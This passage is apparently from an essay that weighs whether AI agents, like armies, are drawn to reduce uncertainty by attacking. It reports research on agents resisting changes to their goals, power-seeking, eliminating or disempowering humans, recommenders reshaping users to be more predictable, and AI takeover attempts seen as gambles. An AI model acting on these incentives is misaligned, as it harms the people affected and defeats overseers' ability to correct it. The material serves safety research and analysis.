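The certain act is also the most likely to be the worst of the three, again with a chance of 38 per cent, so the random agent does not favour certainty as such. For someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals, the certain act is a slightly better guess than either of the others, but that guess will be wrong 62 per cent of the time.

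The bias disappears when there are only two options, because the difference between their expected utilities is equally likely to be positive or negative, however widely each varies. If the only alternative to the certain act is the coin toss, the certain act has the higher expected utility half the time. A random agent that must either attack or wait is therefore equally likely to do either, even if attacking leaves much less to chance.

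This also limits the bias when there are more options. An act has to beat every alternative to be the best, and it has only an even chance of beating any one of them, so its chance of being the best cannot exceed 50 per cent. Gallow also proves a lower limit of 25 per cent with three options and 12.5 per cent with four. So with three options, predictability can move an act's chance of being chosen only between 25 and 50 per cent.

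He finds a stronger effect in one special case. If an agent cares only about outcomes and can bring about any possible outcome with certainty, then whatever its goal, no gamble is better than its best sure option. Wentworth's agent with complete control is in this position, but very few real agents are.

### Would it eliminate other agents?

Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* on an online forum for comments. A reader asked whether his result implied a bias towards eliminating other agents, since a world without them would be more predictable.

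Gallow replied that even if it did, the bias would be small. The agent would be more likely to eliminate others than if it picked an option at random, but with many options, that could still be very unlikely. He also doubted that eliminating people would leave less to chance. His measure covers everything that happens from the moment of the choice, including the struggle as well as the quiet world that might follow. A plan to eliminate people would have to respond to their resistance, and people may be harder to predict when someone is trying to kill them.

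Suppose history could go in four equally likely ways if a machine leaves people alone, which gives a magnitude of 0.5. If the machine tries to eliminate them, the world ends up orderly, but history could take any of eight equally likely routes there, depending on how people fight back. That gives a magnitude of only about 0.35, so trying to eliminate people leaves more to chance than leaving them alone.

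Gallow's reply is weaker if the machine is so strong that resistance hardly matters. If it had a 90 per cent chance of bringing about one particular history and a 10 per cent chance of another, the magnitude of the attempt would be about 0.91. The reply is a good answer to the claim that predictability favours elimination in general, but not to the claim that it does so for a machine with overwhelming superiority. In either case, there would be no bias if the machine could only attack or leave people alone.

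Gallow is similarly cautious about other items on Bostrom's list. A machine that made itself more intelligent would not know what it would choose afterwards, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. If the machine is new and disruptive, its survival may also leave more to chance than its destruction would.

### A bias towards more choices

When an agent with random desires makes a series of decisions, it tends to prefer acts that leave it more choices later on, and this bias can work against the one towards predictability. Gallow imagines a game with a different prize each day. Every day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes, the agent has only a one in five chance of liking Monday's best, so it will wait on Monday four times out of five.

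Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved related results for a standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. He showed that in a range of situations, most possible reward functions make it best for the agent to keep its options open and avoid deactivation. He also extended the results to agents that don't choose perfectly.

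In war this bias could favour waiting. A defender on the three-road border who does nothing today can still invade next week, but an invader can't go back to being at peace. But if the enemy is about to attack and destroy the defender's army, waiting leaves the defender fewer choices.

The two biases conflict in plans for gaining power. If an early move opens up many later choices, many possible plans begin with it, which makes the move more likely. But each of those plans tends to leave more to chance, which makes that plan less likely. In the forum discussion, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

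Having more choices is also different from being safe. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same decision again. Because roulette leads to more possible choices, a random agent may well prefer it.

Gallow's third bias is the closest to Bostrom's original concern. Suppose an agent will soon choose between two prizes, and can first let someone change its desires, after which it would certainly take prize A. If it keeps its desires, it can take whichever prize it prefers. It is comparing the better of two random numbers with a single one, so when all three come from the same bell curve, it keeps its desires two times out of three. Bostrom's pi machine likewise had a reason to stop people from changing its goal. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list,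 but he notes that people might also help the machine achieve its goal.

### Are random desires a fair assumption?

The forum reader also suspected that Gallow's models did not match reality. Gallow answered that his assumptions about rationality were standard, and that any objection should be to how he assigned desires. He had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, given Bostrom's view that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He asked critics to suggest a better one.

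One objection is that engineers train a system for a task, so it seems more likely to end up with a desire to do that task than with one picked at random from all possible desires. Gallow calls this a fair concern and sets it aside for the sake of the argument. The objection matters a good deal for the comparison with armies, because armies have assigned missions and one can ask directly whether certainty helps with them.

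The assumption that desires are independent is also doubtful. A machine that cares only about paperclips values two histories equally if they differ only in whether it rains in Lisbon one afternoon. An even chance of either has a magnitude of 0.71, but the machine values it exactly as much as being certain of one of them. Most goals that people can describe ignore nearly all the details of the world. For an agent with such a goal, the only uncertainty that matters is about the things it cares about, so an act can make the world in general much more predictable without helping the agent at all.

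### Power instead of predictability

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) does not assume independence. He assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of goals is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He asks whether such an agent would seek power, which he defines as the ability to bring about a wide range of probabilities over outcomes.

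How likely a random agent is to choose the position with the wider range depends on what "wider" means. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it, though it will be indifferent if it would never use the addition. If the position lets the agent do better whatever it wants, as a large supply of money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Tarsney acknowledges that real choices rarely meet these conditions, because gaining one option usually means losing another. When he relaxes the conditions so that it no longer matters which outcomes the agent can influence, the tendency towards power gets weaker.

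Tarsney also explains why information is useful for nearly any goal. An agent that learns something without using up resources can still do whatever it would have done otherwise, so its options never get worse. For example, a defender who learns which road the enemy will take can still ignore that information. The case for reducing uncertainty by learning about the world is therefore stronger than the case for reducing it by changing the world, which usually closes off some options. But learning usually takes time or other resources, and Bostrom notes that information has no value to an agent if it would never affect a decision.

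Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two powers. It can rule out one outcome and face an equal chance of the other three, or it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half and leave the others with a sixth each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one terrible will rule out the terrible one, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the four will raise the chance of that one, for an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. The agent's preference between the powers depends on whether it is trying to avoid a disaster or to achieve something rare.

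The results are more informative about agents that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents, whatever their goals, unless they already had excellent prospects or the attempt would require them to give up a great deal. In a world of many competing powers, where nobody can get close to such power and trying is dangerous, Tarsney thinks the theory may predict very little. He adds that precise odds may not matter much for safety, since even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be alarming.

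An agent can sometimes gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and none will give way, one of them can be sure of getting the outcome it wants only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when this would give an agent a reason to disempower the others.

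## What do AI agents do when they are rewarded for avoiding surprise?

Several researchers have built agents that earn reward by avoiding surprise. The agents' behaviour provides evidence beyond what the arguments about random desires could offer. Most of the agents dodged, hid or looked for shelter. Some attacked, usually where attacking was easy or where they could not leave. In most of the experiments, the uncertainty is about what will happen around the agent, such as where an enemy will move next. In a few, it is about the agent's own performance, such as whether a robot will fall over.

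### A reward for the familiar

The best-known method is surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, which Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested on video games and simulated robots. Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, and usually a designer decides what earns them reward, such as points in a game. A SMiRL agent instead works out its reward from a record of what it has seen. Each step of a game goes like this:

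1. The agent chooses an action, using the current situation, a statistical model of the situations it has met so far in this game, and the number of steps played.
2. The game moves on to a new situation.
3. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that its model gave to the new situation, so familiar situations earn more than strange ones.
4. The agent adds the new situation to its record and updates the model.

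The record normally starts afresh with each game, but what the agent has learned about choosing actions carries over.

In the Tetris experiment, the board had 40 squares, and the model recorded how often each square had been full. Suppose a square has been full a tenth of the time. If it is empty at the next step, it adds ln 0.9, or −0.11, to the reward. If it is full, it adds ln 0.1, or −2.30. The agent therefore gets more reward by keeping the square empty, which it can do by completing rows to clear them.

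Because the model keeps changing, an agent can sometimes reduce later surprise by accepting some now. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot in changeable weather. Building a shelter puts the robot in unfamiliar situations at first, but the inside of the shelter becomes more familiar every day.

### Dodging, bracing and shooting

The Tetris agent played almost perfectly after 3,000 rounds of training and never lost. It did as well as an agent that received a penalty for losing. Two agents rewarded for novelty got worse over time because they built increasingly varied heaps of blocks.

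Berseth and colleagues write in their introduction that the agent learned to shoot enemies in the video game Doom. But the main Doom result is evidence of evasion, because in their results the agent learned to dodge the enemies' fireballs, and they scored it by how much damage it took.

With no opponent in its environment, the simulated two-legged robot braced itself against the ground at the edge of a cliff and kept its balance on a pedestal while objects hit it. On a treadmill moving backwards at one metre per second, it jumped forward to stay on longer. It fell less often than robots rewarded for novelty, some of which jumped off the cliff.

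The clearest example of seeking shelter comes from a game called HauntedHouse, in which enemies chase the agent but cannot enter a safe room. The doors leading to the room change position from game to game. When rewarded only for avoiding surprise, the agent did not explore enough to find the room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early in the game but much less later.

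In the Atari game Assault, the agent hid on the left side of the screen, but it was also good at shooting ships.

### Worlds that will not keep still

The method works best where something outside the agent keeps causing disruption. To measure this, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the situations met by a SMiRL agent, a novelty-seeking agent and one that acted at random. The table shows how far the entropy for the first two differed from that of the random agent in six games. A negative total means the game is disorderly by itself and skilled play can make it calmer.

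| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | SMiRL agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris, pieces keep falling whatever the agent does. Random play is therefore almost as disorderly as deliberate novelty-seeking, and a skilled agent has a lot of disorder to remove. In Berzerk, the SMiRL agent was only slightly more orderly than the random one, so avoiding surprise gave it little incentive to learn. In River Raid, the SMiRL agent met more varied situations than the random agent, so it failed even at avoiding surprise.

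Berseth and colleagues chose their main test games because they were disorderly, and expected the method to do badly on most Atari games. Its success in the chosen games therefore does not show that avoiding surprise produces skilled behaviour in general. By the same reasoning, an army that only wanted to avoid surprise would have little reason to invade a completely predictable neighbour.

### Why not hide in a dark room?

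SMiRL draws on Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living things survive by staying in the kinds of situations they expect. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate directly, so the theory uses free energy, which *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* defines as an upper bound on surprise. Lowering free energy therefore lowers the maximum possible surprise. Ovalle and Lucas (2020) explain in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* that a creature can lower its free energy by changing its beliefs or by seeking out situations that match them.

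The best-known objection is that a creature trying to avoid surprise should go into a dark room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's version. He concludes that because this option has so little appeal, perception and action must have some purpose besides reducing surprise.

Supporters of the theory reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of a creature's situations from their entropy given a model. The model includes expectations from evolution and experience, such as having enough water, so most creatures would find it very surprising to be shut in a dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not. A day in the dark would carry 6.6 bits of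 surprise for a person whose model gives it a probability of 1 per cent, but 0.15 bits for a bat whose model gives it 90 per cent.

This answers the objection, but it also makes expectations take the place of goals. An animal that "expects" to be fed behaves much like one that wants food, and we can't use the theory to predict whether an animal will hide, build or hunt unless we know what the animal expects. In Wentworth's argument, too, the model represented the agent's goal.

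Two experiments show how much an agent's expectations matter. When Berseth and colleagues started the Tetris agent's record with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble it. Ovalle and Lucas tested an agent on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly between pipes. They measured surprise only in a signal showing whether the bird was alive. Even an untrained agent kept the bird alive for 19 to 62 steps, so the agent came to expect the "alive" signal and learned to keep flying.

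A standard SMiRL agent has no inherited expectations to discourage it from hiding to avoid surprise. In Doom, agents tried to die as soon as possible because each new game began in a familiar place, so Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents piled the pieces into one tower to end the game early. The researchers prevented this by clearing the board after a loss and letting the game continue.

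The same reward can also make an agent stand still in one environment and chase things in another. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) put a surprise-minimizing agent in a field of randomly moving butterflies. The agent caught them, which stopped the scene from changing. In a maze where nothing else moved, it stood still. An agent rewarded for surprise found its way through the maze and avoided the butterflies.

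### Withdraw, fortify or conquer?

Whether an agent hides or attacks depends partly on how its designers measure surprise. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces IC2, a successor to SMiRL for agents that see only part of their surroundings. One test world has an empty room and a room of moving particles, which the agent can stop permanently by tagging them.

Suppose a single particle wanders evenly over eight squares, which gives three bits of entropy. The agent can hide in the empty room, watch from a place where it sees all eight squares, or stop the particle. Ignoring the time it takes to get into position, these are the entropies in bits:

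| | What the agent sees | Its belief about the particle at any moment | Its beliefs combined over the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Watch | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Stop the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward depends only on what the agent sees, hiding works as well as stopping the particle and is easier. If it depends on the agent's belief at each moment, watching the particle is enough. Only stopping the particle gets the best score in the last column, because a moving particle keeps adding new positions to the record even if the agent always knows where it is. Rhinehart and colleagues aimed to reduce this last kind of entropy, though their main reward also encouraged exploration with a bonus for uncertain beliefs.

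Their experiments fit this pattern. The SMiRL agent often hid in the empty room. An agent rewarded for information found the particles but only watched them, while IC2 found and stopped them. In a Doom arena where monsters approached from all sides, the information-seeking agent kept a nearby monster in the middle of its view. IC2 turned steadily and shot the monsters, even though it got no reward for killing them. In the example of the three-road border, the information-seeking agent's behavior is like posting scouts, and IC2's is like invading.

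The Doom result is the best evidence in these studies that rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise can lead it to attack. But the agent could only turn left, turn right or shoot, so it had no way to leave. Another version shot the nearest monsters and then kept turning back and forth over the area it had just cleared, which was about as close to hiding as it could get. The particles were also easy opponents, because they could not fight back and tagging one stopped it permanently.

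These experiments suggest when each response is worthwhile. Withdrawal suits an agent that nobody can follow and whose reward ignores what it can't see. Fortification, as in HauntedHouse, requires the agent to find or build a refuge and tolerate more surprise while doing so. Conquest removes the source of the surprise, so it is most worthwhile when the disturbance would otherwise last a long time and the attack is likely to succeed. None of these experiments let an agent choose among all three against an opponent that learned from experience, as a real enemy would.

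Rhinehart and colleagues warned that several robots with this kind of reward would probably learn to trap or disable each other, because each would be a source of uncertainty for the others. A robot near living things might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would make the future more predictable. The researchers did not test either prediction.

### Making people easier to predict

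People can also be a source of surprise, and an agent can influence them without force. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) simulated a controller that sets hourly electricity prices for office workers. They rewarded the controller mainly for keeping the building's energy bill low, and added a SMiRL reward for keeping the workers' electricity use similar from day to day. Halving the day-to-day spread in one hour's use raises the SMiRL reward for that hour by an average of 0.69, before weighting.

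The controller with the extra reward learned about twice as fast, settling after roughly 50,000 steps instead of 110,000. Its final energy bill was about the same, and the workers' energy use was steadier. Giving the extra reward a weight of 0.12 worked best, 0.01 made little difference, and 0.25 or more gave worse results than leaving it out.

The workers also moved much of their electricity use to just before the expensive hours. If many offices did this, they would create a new peak for the grid. Arnold and colleagues point out that their simulation did not count this as a cost. The controller used prices to smooth demand, as Thompson's organizations do.

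A system can also have an incentive to change people without an added reward for avoiding surprise. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they will later have to predict. As in Russell's argument about social media, a news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can gain by making its audience easier to predict.

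Krueger and colleagues first tested this with a simple problem. A system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero next time. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always predicting zero for both gives a total average squared error of 2. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second adds about 0.25 to the error on the first but removes the error on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25.

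Systems with ordinary training almost never learned to make their own future task easier, because their training counted only the current error. Many did learn this when Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners that had made their future task easier did better in the comparison, so more copies of them survived. These learners gave up some accuracy now for more later. This is the kind of evidence needed to support Russell's argument, although it comes from an artificial problem.

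Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service in which seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the audience faster. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above about 60 per cent, and less when it was below.

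The researchers also tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that a learner would not benefit from the changes it had made. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well for the news service. Some change in the simulated audience was unavoidable, so the experiment shows only that the training method can make the change larger or faster.

### Without a reward for predictability

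In most of these studies, the researchers made predictability part of the reward, so the results show what agents do when they already have a reason to avoid surprise. They do not show that a mission alone would give agents that reason. Krueger and colleagues' recommender is a partial exception because its only task was to predict clicks accurately, though making people predictable is very close to that task.

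Rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise improves its performance only in some cases. In *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization*, Chen (2020) added such a reward to the normal score in two video games. In BossFight, where the player avoids lasers and tries to destroy a spaceship, this improved performance on levels the agent had not seen. In CoinRun, a simple version of the reward made little difference on new levels. When the reward for avoiding surprise outweighed the score, the agent performed poorly, much as the energy controller did worse with too much weight on steady use.

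Ordinary reinforcement learning agents have no incentive to behave predictably, according to Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*. Designers often encourage them to act randomly so that they explore. When Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave simulated cars an extra reward for predictable driving, the cars drove about 10 per cent more slowly on a highway and stopped overtaking. At a roundabout, they instead drove through at a constant high speed to get away from the main source of complexity.

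*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared mice with AI agents. Eight mice crossed an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at them. The agents trained in a simulated version, with a reward for reaching the goal and an equal penalty for getting caught. The mice succeeded 86 per cent of the time and the agents about 80 per cent. Having a goal and a pursuer was not enough to make the standard agents cautious. They went almost straight for the goal and did not wait in any of 1,000 runs, while the mice waited near the entrance in about 28 per cent of runs.

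Adding a penalty for surprise did not make the agents wait either. Han and colleagues think this was because the penalty applied to every unexpected change, including an escape from danger to safety. The test is weak evidence against SMiRL, because it measured surprise by errors in the agent's predictions instead of by how familiar a situation was. The paper's formula also has the opposite sign from Berseth and colleagues' and, taken literally, would reward surprise.

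Han and colleagues had more success with an agent that learned mainly from its worst experiences and received a penalty in situations where its possible actions had very different expected results. These situations typically arose when the predator appeared or came closer. The agent waited in about 32 per cent of runs, slightly more often than the mice.

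## When does the mission alone favour certainty, and when does it favour attack?

Whether an agent should care about uncertainty depends on how its task rewards success and failure. If an agent wants only to complete its task and has no budget, rank or habits to protect, the uncertainty that matters to it is mainly how widely a plan's possible final results vary.

### Adding up a total

Suppose the task is to deliver as much grain as possible, and the agent maximizes the expected number of tonnes. If it takes the coast road, it is sure to deliver 50 tonnes. If it takes the mountain road, it has an even chance of delivering 100 tonnes or, if the pass is closed, nothing. Both roads average 50 tonnes, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. If it could deliver 102 tonnes through the open pass, it would choose the mountain road despite the even chance of delivering nothing, because it would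 not accept a lower average to make the result more predictable.

This indifference can disappear if a bad result ends the task. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied agents that maximize expected total reward but must stop when their resources run out. They proved that an agent with plenty of resources picks the action with the best average. An agent with few resources and a long time left tends to play safe, because stopping would forfeit all later rewards. With few resources and little time left, it tends to gamble, because it can't lose more than it has.

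One of their examples is an AI assistant with a single answer left to give to a user whose patience is at 10 points. A moderate answer gains 10 points 90 per cent of the time and otherwise loses 20, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 points 95 per cent of the time and otherwise loses 100, for an average of 4.5. But the conversation ends when the user's patience reaches zero, so the assistant can lose only 10 points. The moderate answer is therefore worth an average of 8 points to the assistant and the detailed answer 9, so it gives the detailed one. The user bears the rest of any loss. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would not change the assistant's choice, because it would still lose only 10.

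So an agent can look timid or reckless without having any preference for or against risk. A commander with one day's supplies left might likewise risk the whole army in a battle they would have avoided a month earlier.

### Pass or fail

Many military missions have a threshold. A column sent to relieve a besieged town has to get there before the garrison surrenders, and arriving a day early is hardly better than arriving an hour early. Call the time to spare the margin, and suppose that it follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, which measures its spread. The mission succeeds if the margin is above zero, and the chance of that is:

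P(success) = Φ(m/s)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the chance that a quantity following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value. Only the ratio of m to s matters, because it is the number of standard deviations between the expected result and failure.

| Expected margin | Chance of success if s = 2 | Chance of success if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
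| 1 (ahead) | 69% | 84% |
| −1 (behind) | 31% | 16% |

Halving the spread in a column's possible arrival times raises its chance of arriving in time if it already expects to do so, which gives a likely winner reason to prefer certainty. If the column expects to be late, halving the spread lowers that chance, so a likely loser has reason to gamble.

Coaches face the same choice. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) uses this ratio to work out when a team should accept a worse average score in exchange for a better chance of winning. In one basketball example, the weaker team makes half its two-point shots and 55 per cent of its free throws. The stronger team can foul on purpose, which makes the weaker team take two free throws instead of a shot. This raises the weaker team's average from 1 point to 1.1, but roughly halves the variance (the square of the standard deviation).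 A stronger team that has a fair lead and not too much time left should therefore foul.

An underdog does the reverse. Skinner imagines an American football team that can choose a 3-yard run that works 90 per cent of the time, a 10-yard pass that works 25 per cent of the time, or a 50-yard pass that works 2 per cent of the time. The run gains the most on average (2.7 yards) and the long pass the least (1 yard). The team should run if it needs fewer than about 2.8 yards per play, and throw the long pass if it needs more than about 4.9. The second figure is rough because a bell curve poorly describes a plan that needs one lucky throw. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) likewise advises underdogs to give up expected points to increase variance, and favourites to give them up to reduce it.

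*Hail Mary Pass* (2023) finds exceptions in a model of a contest where two rivals keep making an effort until the leader wins or one drops out. If the risky move offers a large enough gain, both should take it. If the gain is moderate, the leader should also take it when the follower is close to giving up, for what the paper calls a preemptive motive. A general who is winning might similarly risk attacking an exhausted enemy.

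The spread also matters less in a long contest. If plays are independent, the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of plays, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. A side with an expected lead of 0.1 per play and a standard deviation of 1 wins 58 per cent of the time over four plays and 98 per cent over 400. Skinner concludes that an underdog should keep the game short.

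This gives a weaker state a military reason to prefer one decisive campaign to a long war, even if it doesn't expect the campaign to go to plan. It would fit Lindley's finding that states starting preventive or preemptive wars were, on average, weaker. Such a state would attack because it wanted a less predictable result.

### Twenty steps in a row

An agent has a stronger reason to control its surroundings when its plan depends on many things going right. If each of 20 steps works 95 per cent of the time and any failure ruins the plan, the plan works 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99 per cent per step, it works 82 per cent of the time.

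Suppose an enemy causes four of every five failures, so that removing it would raise the reliability of each step from 95 to 99 per cent, but a failed attack would end the mission. For a plan with 20 steps, the attack is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.36/0.82, or 44 per cent. The threshold is 81 per cent for a plan with five steps and less than 2 per cent for one with 100. A very long mission can therefore justify an attack that is very likely to fail, because the mission is almost sure to fail without it.

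The argument holds only if one failed step ruins the whole plan. If the agent could retry each failed step once, with the same 95 per cent chance of success, each step would succeed 99.75 per cent of the time and the whole plan would succeed 95 per cent of the time. Spare lorries and extra days would then raise the mission's chance of success more than removing the enemy completely, even if removing it carried no risk.

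Real AI agents fail more often on longer tasks, but researchers disagree about the pattern. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The agent then has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. It would complete tasks about a third as long 80 per cent of the time.

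Ord changed his mind in 2026, after analyses suggested that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose steps fail 1 per cent of the time in half of all tasks and 10 per cent in the other half. The average failure rate starts at 5.5 per cent per step. After 20 steps, most of the surviving tasks are easy, and the average is down to about 2.2 per cent, although no task has become easier. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by running the same task many times.

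*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which success falls faster than it would if each step failed independently. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 76 per cent of short tasks. Independent failures would predict 33 per cent on tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22 per cent. Across all ten models tested, however, the average fell from 76 per cent to 50.5, less than the fall to about 34 that the same calculation would predict. The twenty-step calculation fairly illustrates why long plans are fragile, but its estimate can be too high or too low for a particular agent.

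### When noise changes nothing

Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system with feedback, gives two reasons why an agent may not need more control over an uncertain world. One, called certainty equivalence, applies to the standard linear-quadratic problem. In this problem, the next situation depends linearly on the present one and on the agent's action, random noise averages zero, and penalties rise with the square of the error and the square of the effort.

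Suppose a pilot is x metres from the middle of a channel and steers the boat u metres, after which the current pushes it a random distance d. The expected cost is:

E[(x + u + d)² + u²] = (x + u)² + u² + Var(d)

The last term is the variance of the current's push, which the pilot's steering doesn't affect. The best choice is u = −x/2, so a pilot who is 4 metres off course should steer 2 metres back whether the water is calm or rough, although rough water makes the expected result worse. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) sets out the version for many steps, in which the best controller acts as if every disturbance would equal its average of zero. *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems* (2025) applies the same principle to a controller that adds a random signal to its own actions, and the best strength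 of correction stays the same.

However, the theorem takes the noise as given. Calming the water to reduce the variance from 9 to 1 would be worth up to 8 units of cost to the pilot. Certainty equivalence shows that a noisier world need not call for stronger corrections, but not that removing the source of the noise is pointless. It also depends on squared costs and the absence of hard limits. If the boat sinks when it touches the bank, the mission is pass-or-fail and the pilot should care about the size of the waves.

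The other reason is the minimal intervention principle. Todorov and Jordan developed it in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* to explain why people reach the same goal with movements that differ every time. The principle is that the best controller corrects a deviation only if it interferes with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation gains nothing and can do damage, because it takes effort and stronger muscle commands are noisier. Their companion paper, *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), describes allowing harmless variation as the best strategy under uncertainty.

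In one of their simulations, two objects started 20 centimetres apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. The best controller brought them close together every time but let the meeting place vary widely. When the task instead required the midpoint between them to be at zero, the controller kept the midpoint steady and let the distance between the objects vary. Their analysis also showed that the best controller amplifies chance deviations that make the rest of the task easier. An agent using this controller can therefore deliberately make its own path less predictable.

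Todorov and Jordan also considered a controller that must follow a planned path as well as complete the task. They proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, shifting weight from the task to other aims makes performance on the task worse. An army ordered to reach the port by Friday does worse at this if it also insists that every battalion pass each village on schedule.

People do not follow the principle strictly. In *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables*, Rácz and Valero-Cuevas (2013) found that people holding an object still with three fingers also actively controlled variations that made no difference to the grip. The principle describes an ideal controller. A trained AI system may also fall short of that ideal and suppress harmless variation.

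The principle restrains even an ideal agent more on some missions than on others. Most of what the enemy does elsewhere is irrelevant to getting one convoy to a port, but very little of it is irrelevant to keeping a country safe for a century.

### From certainty to attack

An agent that would benefit from certainty still has to choose how to get it. Suppose a defender can wait, with m = 1 and s = 2, or attack, which would reduce s to 1. Waiting succeeds with probability Φ(0.5), so attacking is better only if its expected margin is above 0.5. The defender can therefore give up as much as half of its expected margin for a more predictable battle. If the attack instead raised s to 3, because the army had to cross unfamiliar country, it would need an expected margin above 1.5.

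The calculation changes for a defender that expects to lose, because uncertainty improves its chances. With m = −1 and s = 2, an attack that reduced s to 1 would be worthwhile only if it also cut the expected shortfall to less than 0.5. An attack that raised s to 4 would be worthwhile as long as the expected shortfall stayed below 2. The same mission can therefore lead a strong army to attack to reduce uncertainty and a weak one to attack to increase it.

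If the strong army's attack has an expected margin of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1, it succeeds 76 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for waiting. The attack therefore looks worthwhile, provided several conditions hold.

The mission favours attack only if attack reduces uncertainty with the smallest loss of expected margin. Suppose the defender could also bring s down to 1 by sending out scouts and moving its reserves closer to the border, lowering its expected margin by 0.1. It would then succeed 82 per cent of the time and have no reason to attack. An agent that considers only waiting and attacking can therefore make the wrong choice even if it calculates correctly.

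The attack's own risks must also be small. A bell curve for the battle leaves out events such as another country joining the war. The attack would lose its advantage if it carried a separate 9 per cent risk of an event like that, and the event made success impossible.

As at the river crossing, the enemy must also be likely to attack. The figure of 69 per cent applies if an enemy attack is certain. If it is uncertain, attacking is better only if the chance of an enemy attack is above about 78 per cent.

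Finally, the mission favours attack only if its objective leaves out most of the attack's side effects. In the example, attacking adds about 7 percentage points to the chance of success, so an agent would wait if it valued the lives and towns lost in the attack at more than about a fifteenth of the value of success. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' example of an assistant shows that an agent can leave such losses out of its calculation even when its designers include a penalty for them, if its task ends before it bears the loss.

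None of these conditions involves organizational interest, so a mission can be enough to produce a preference for attack. But the preference depends on particular facts about the enemy, the alternatives and the objective, and a small change in any of them can reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reach a similar view about AI and power in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They argue that more resources or freedom of action may help a system achieve its objective, but that this does not mean every capable system must seek them. Gallow's bias towards predictable acts does not affect a choice between only two options.

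### A takeover attempt as a gamble

As with Bostrom's pi machine, an AI's attempt to take control from people might fail, so an AI that dislikes risk has a reason not to try. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, and paying them to cooperate.

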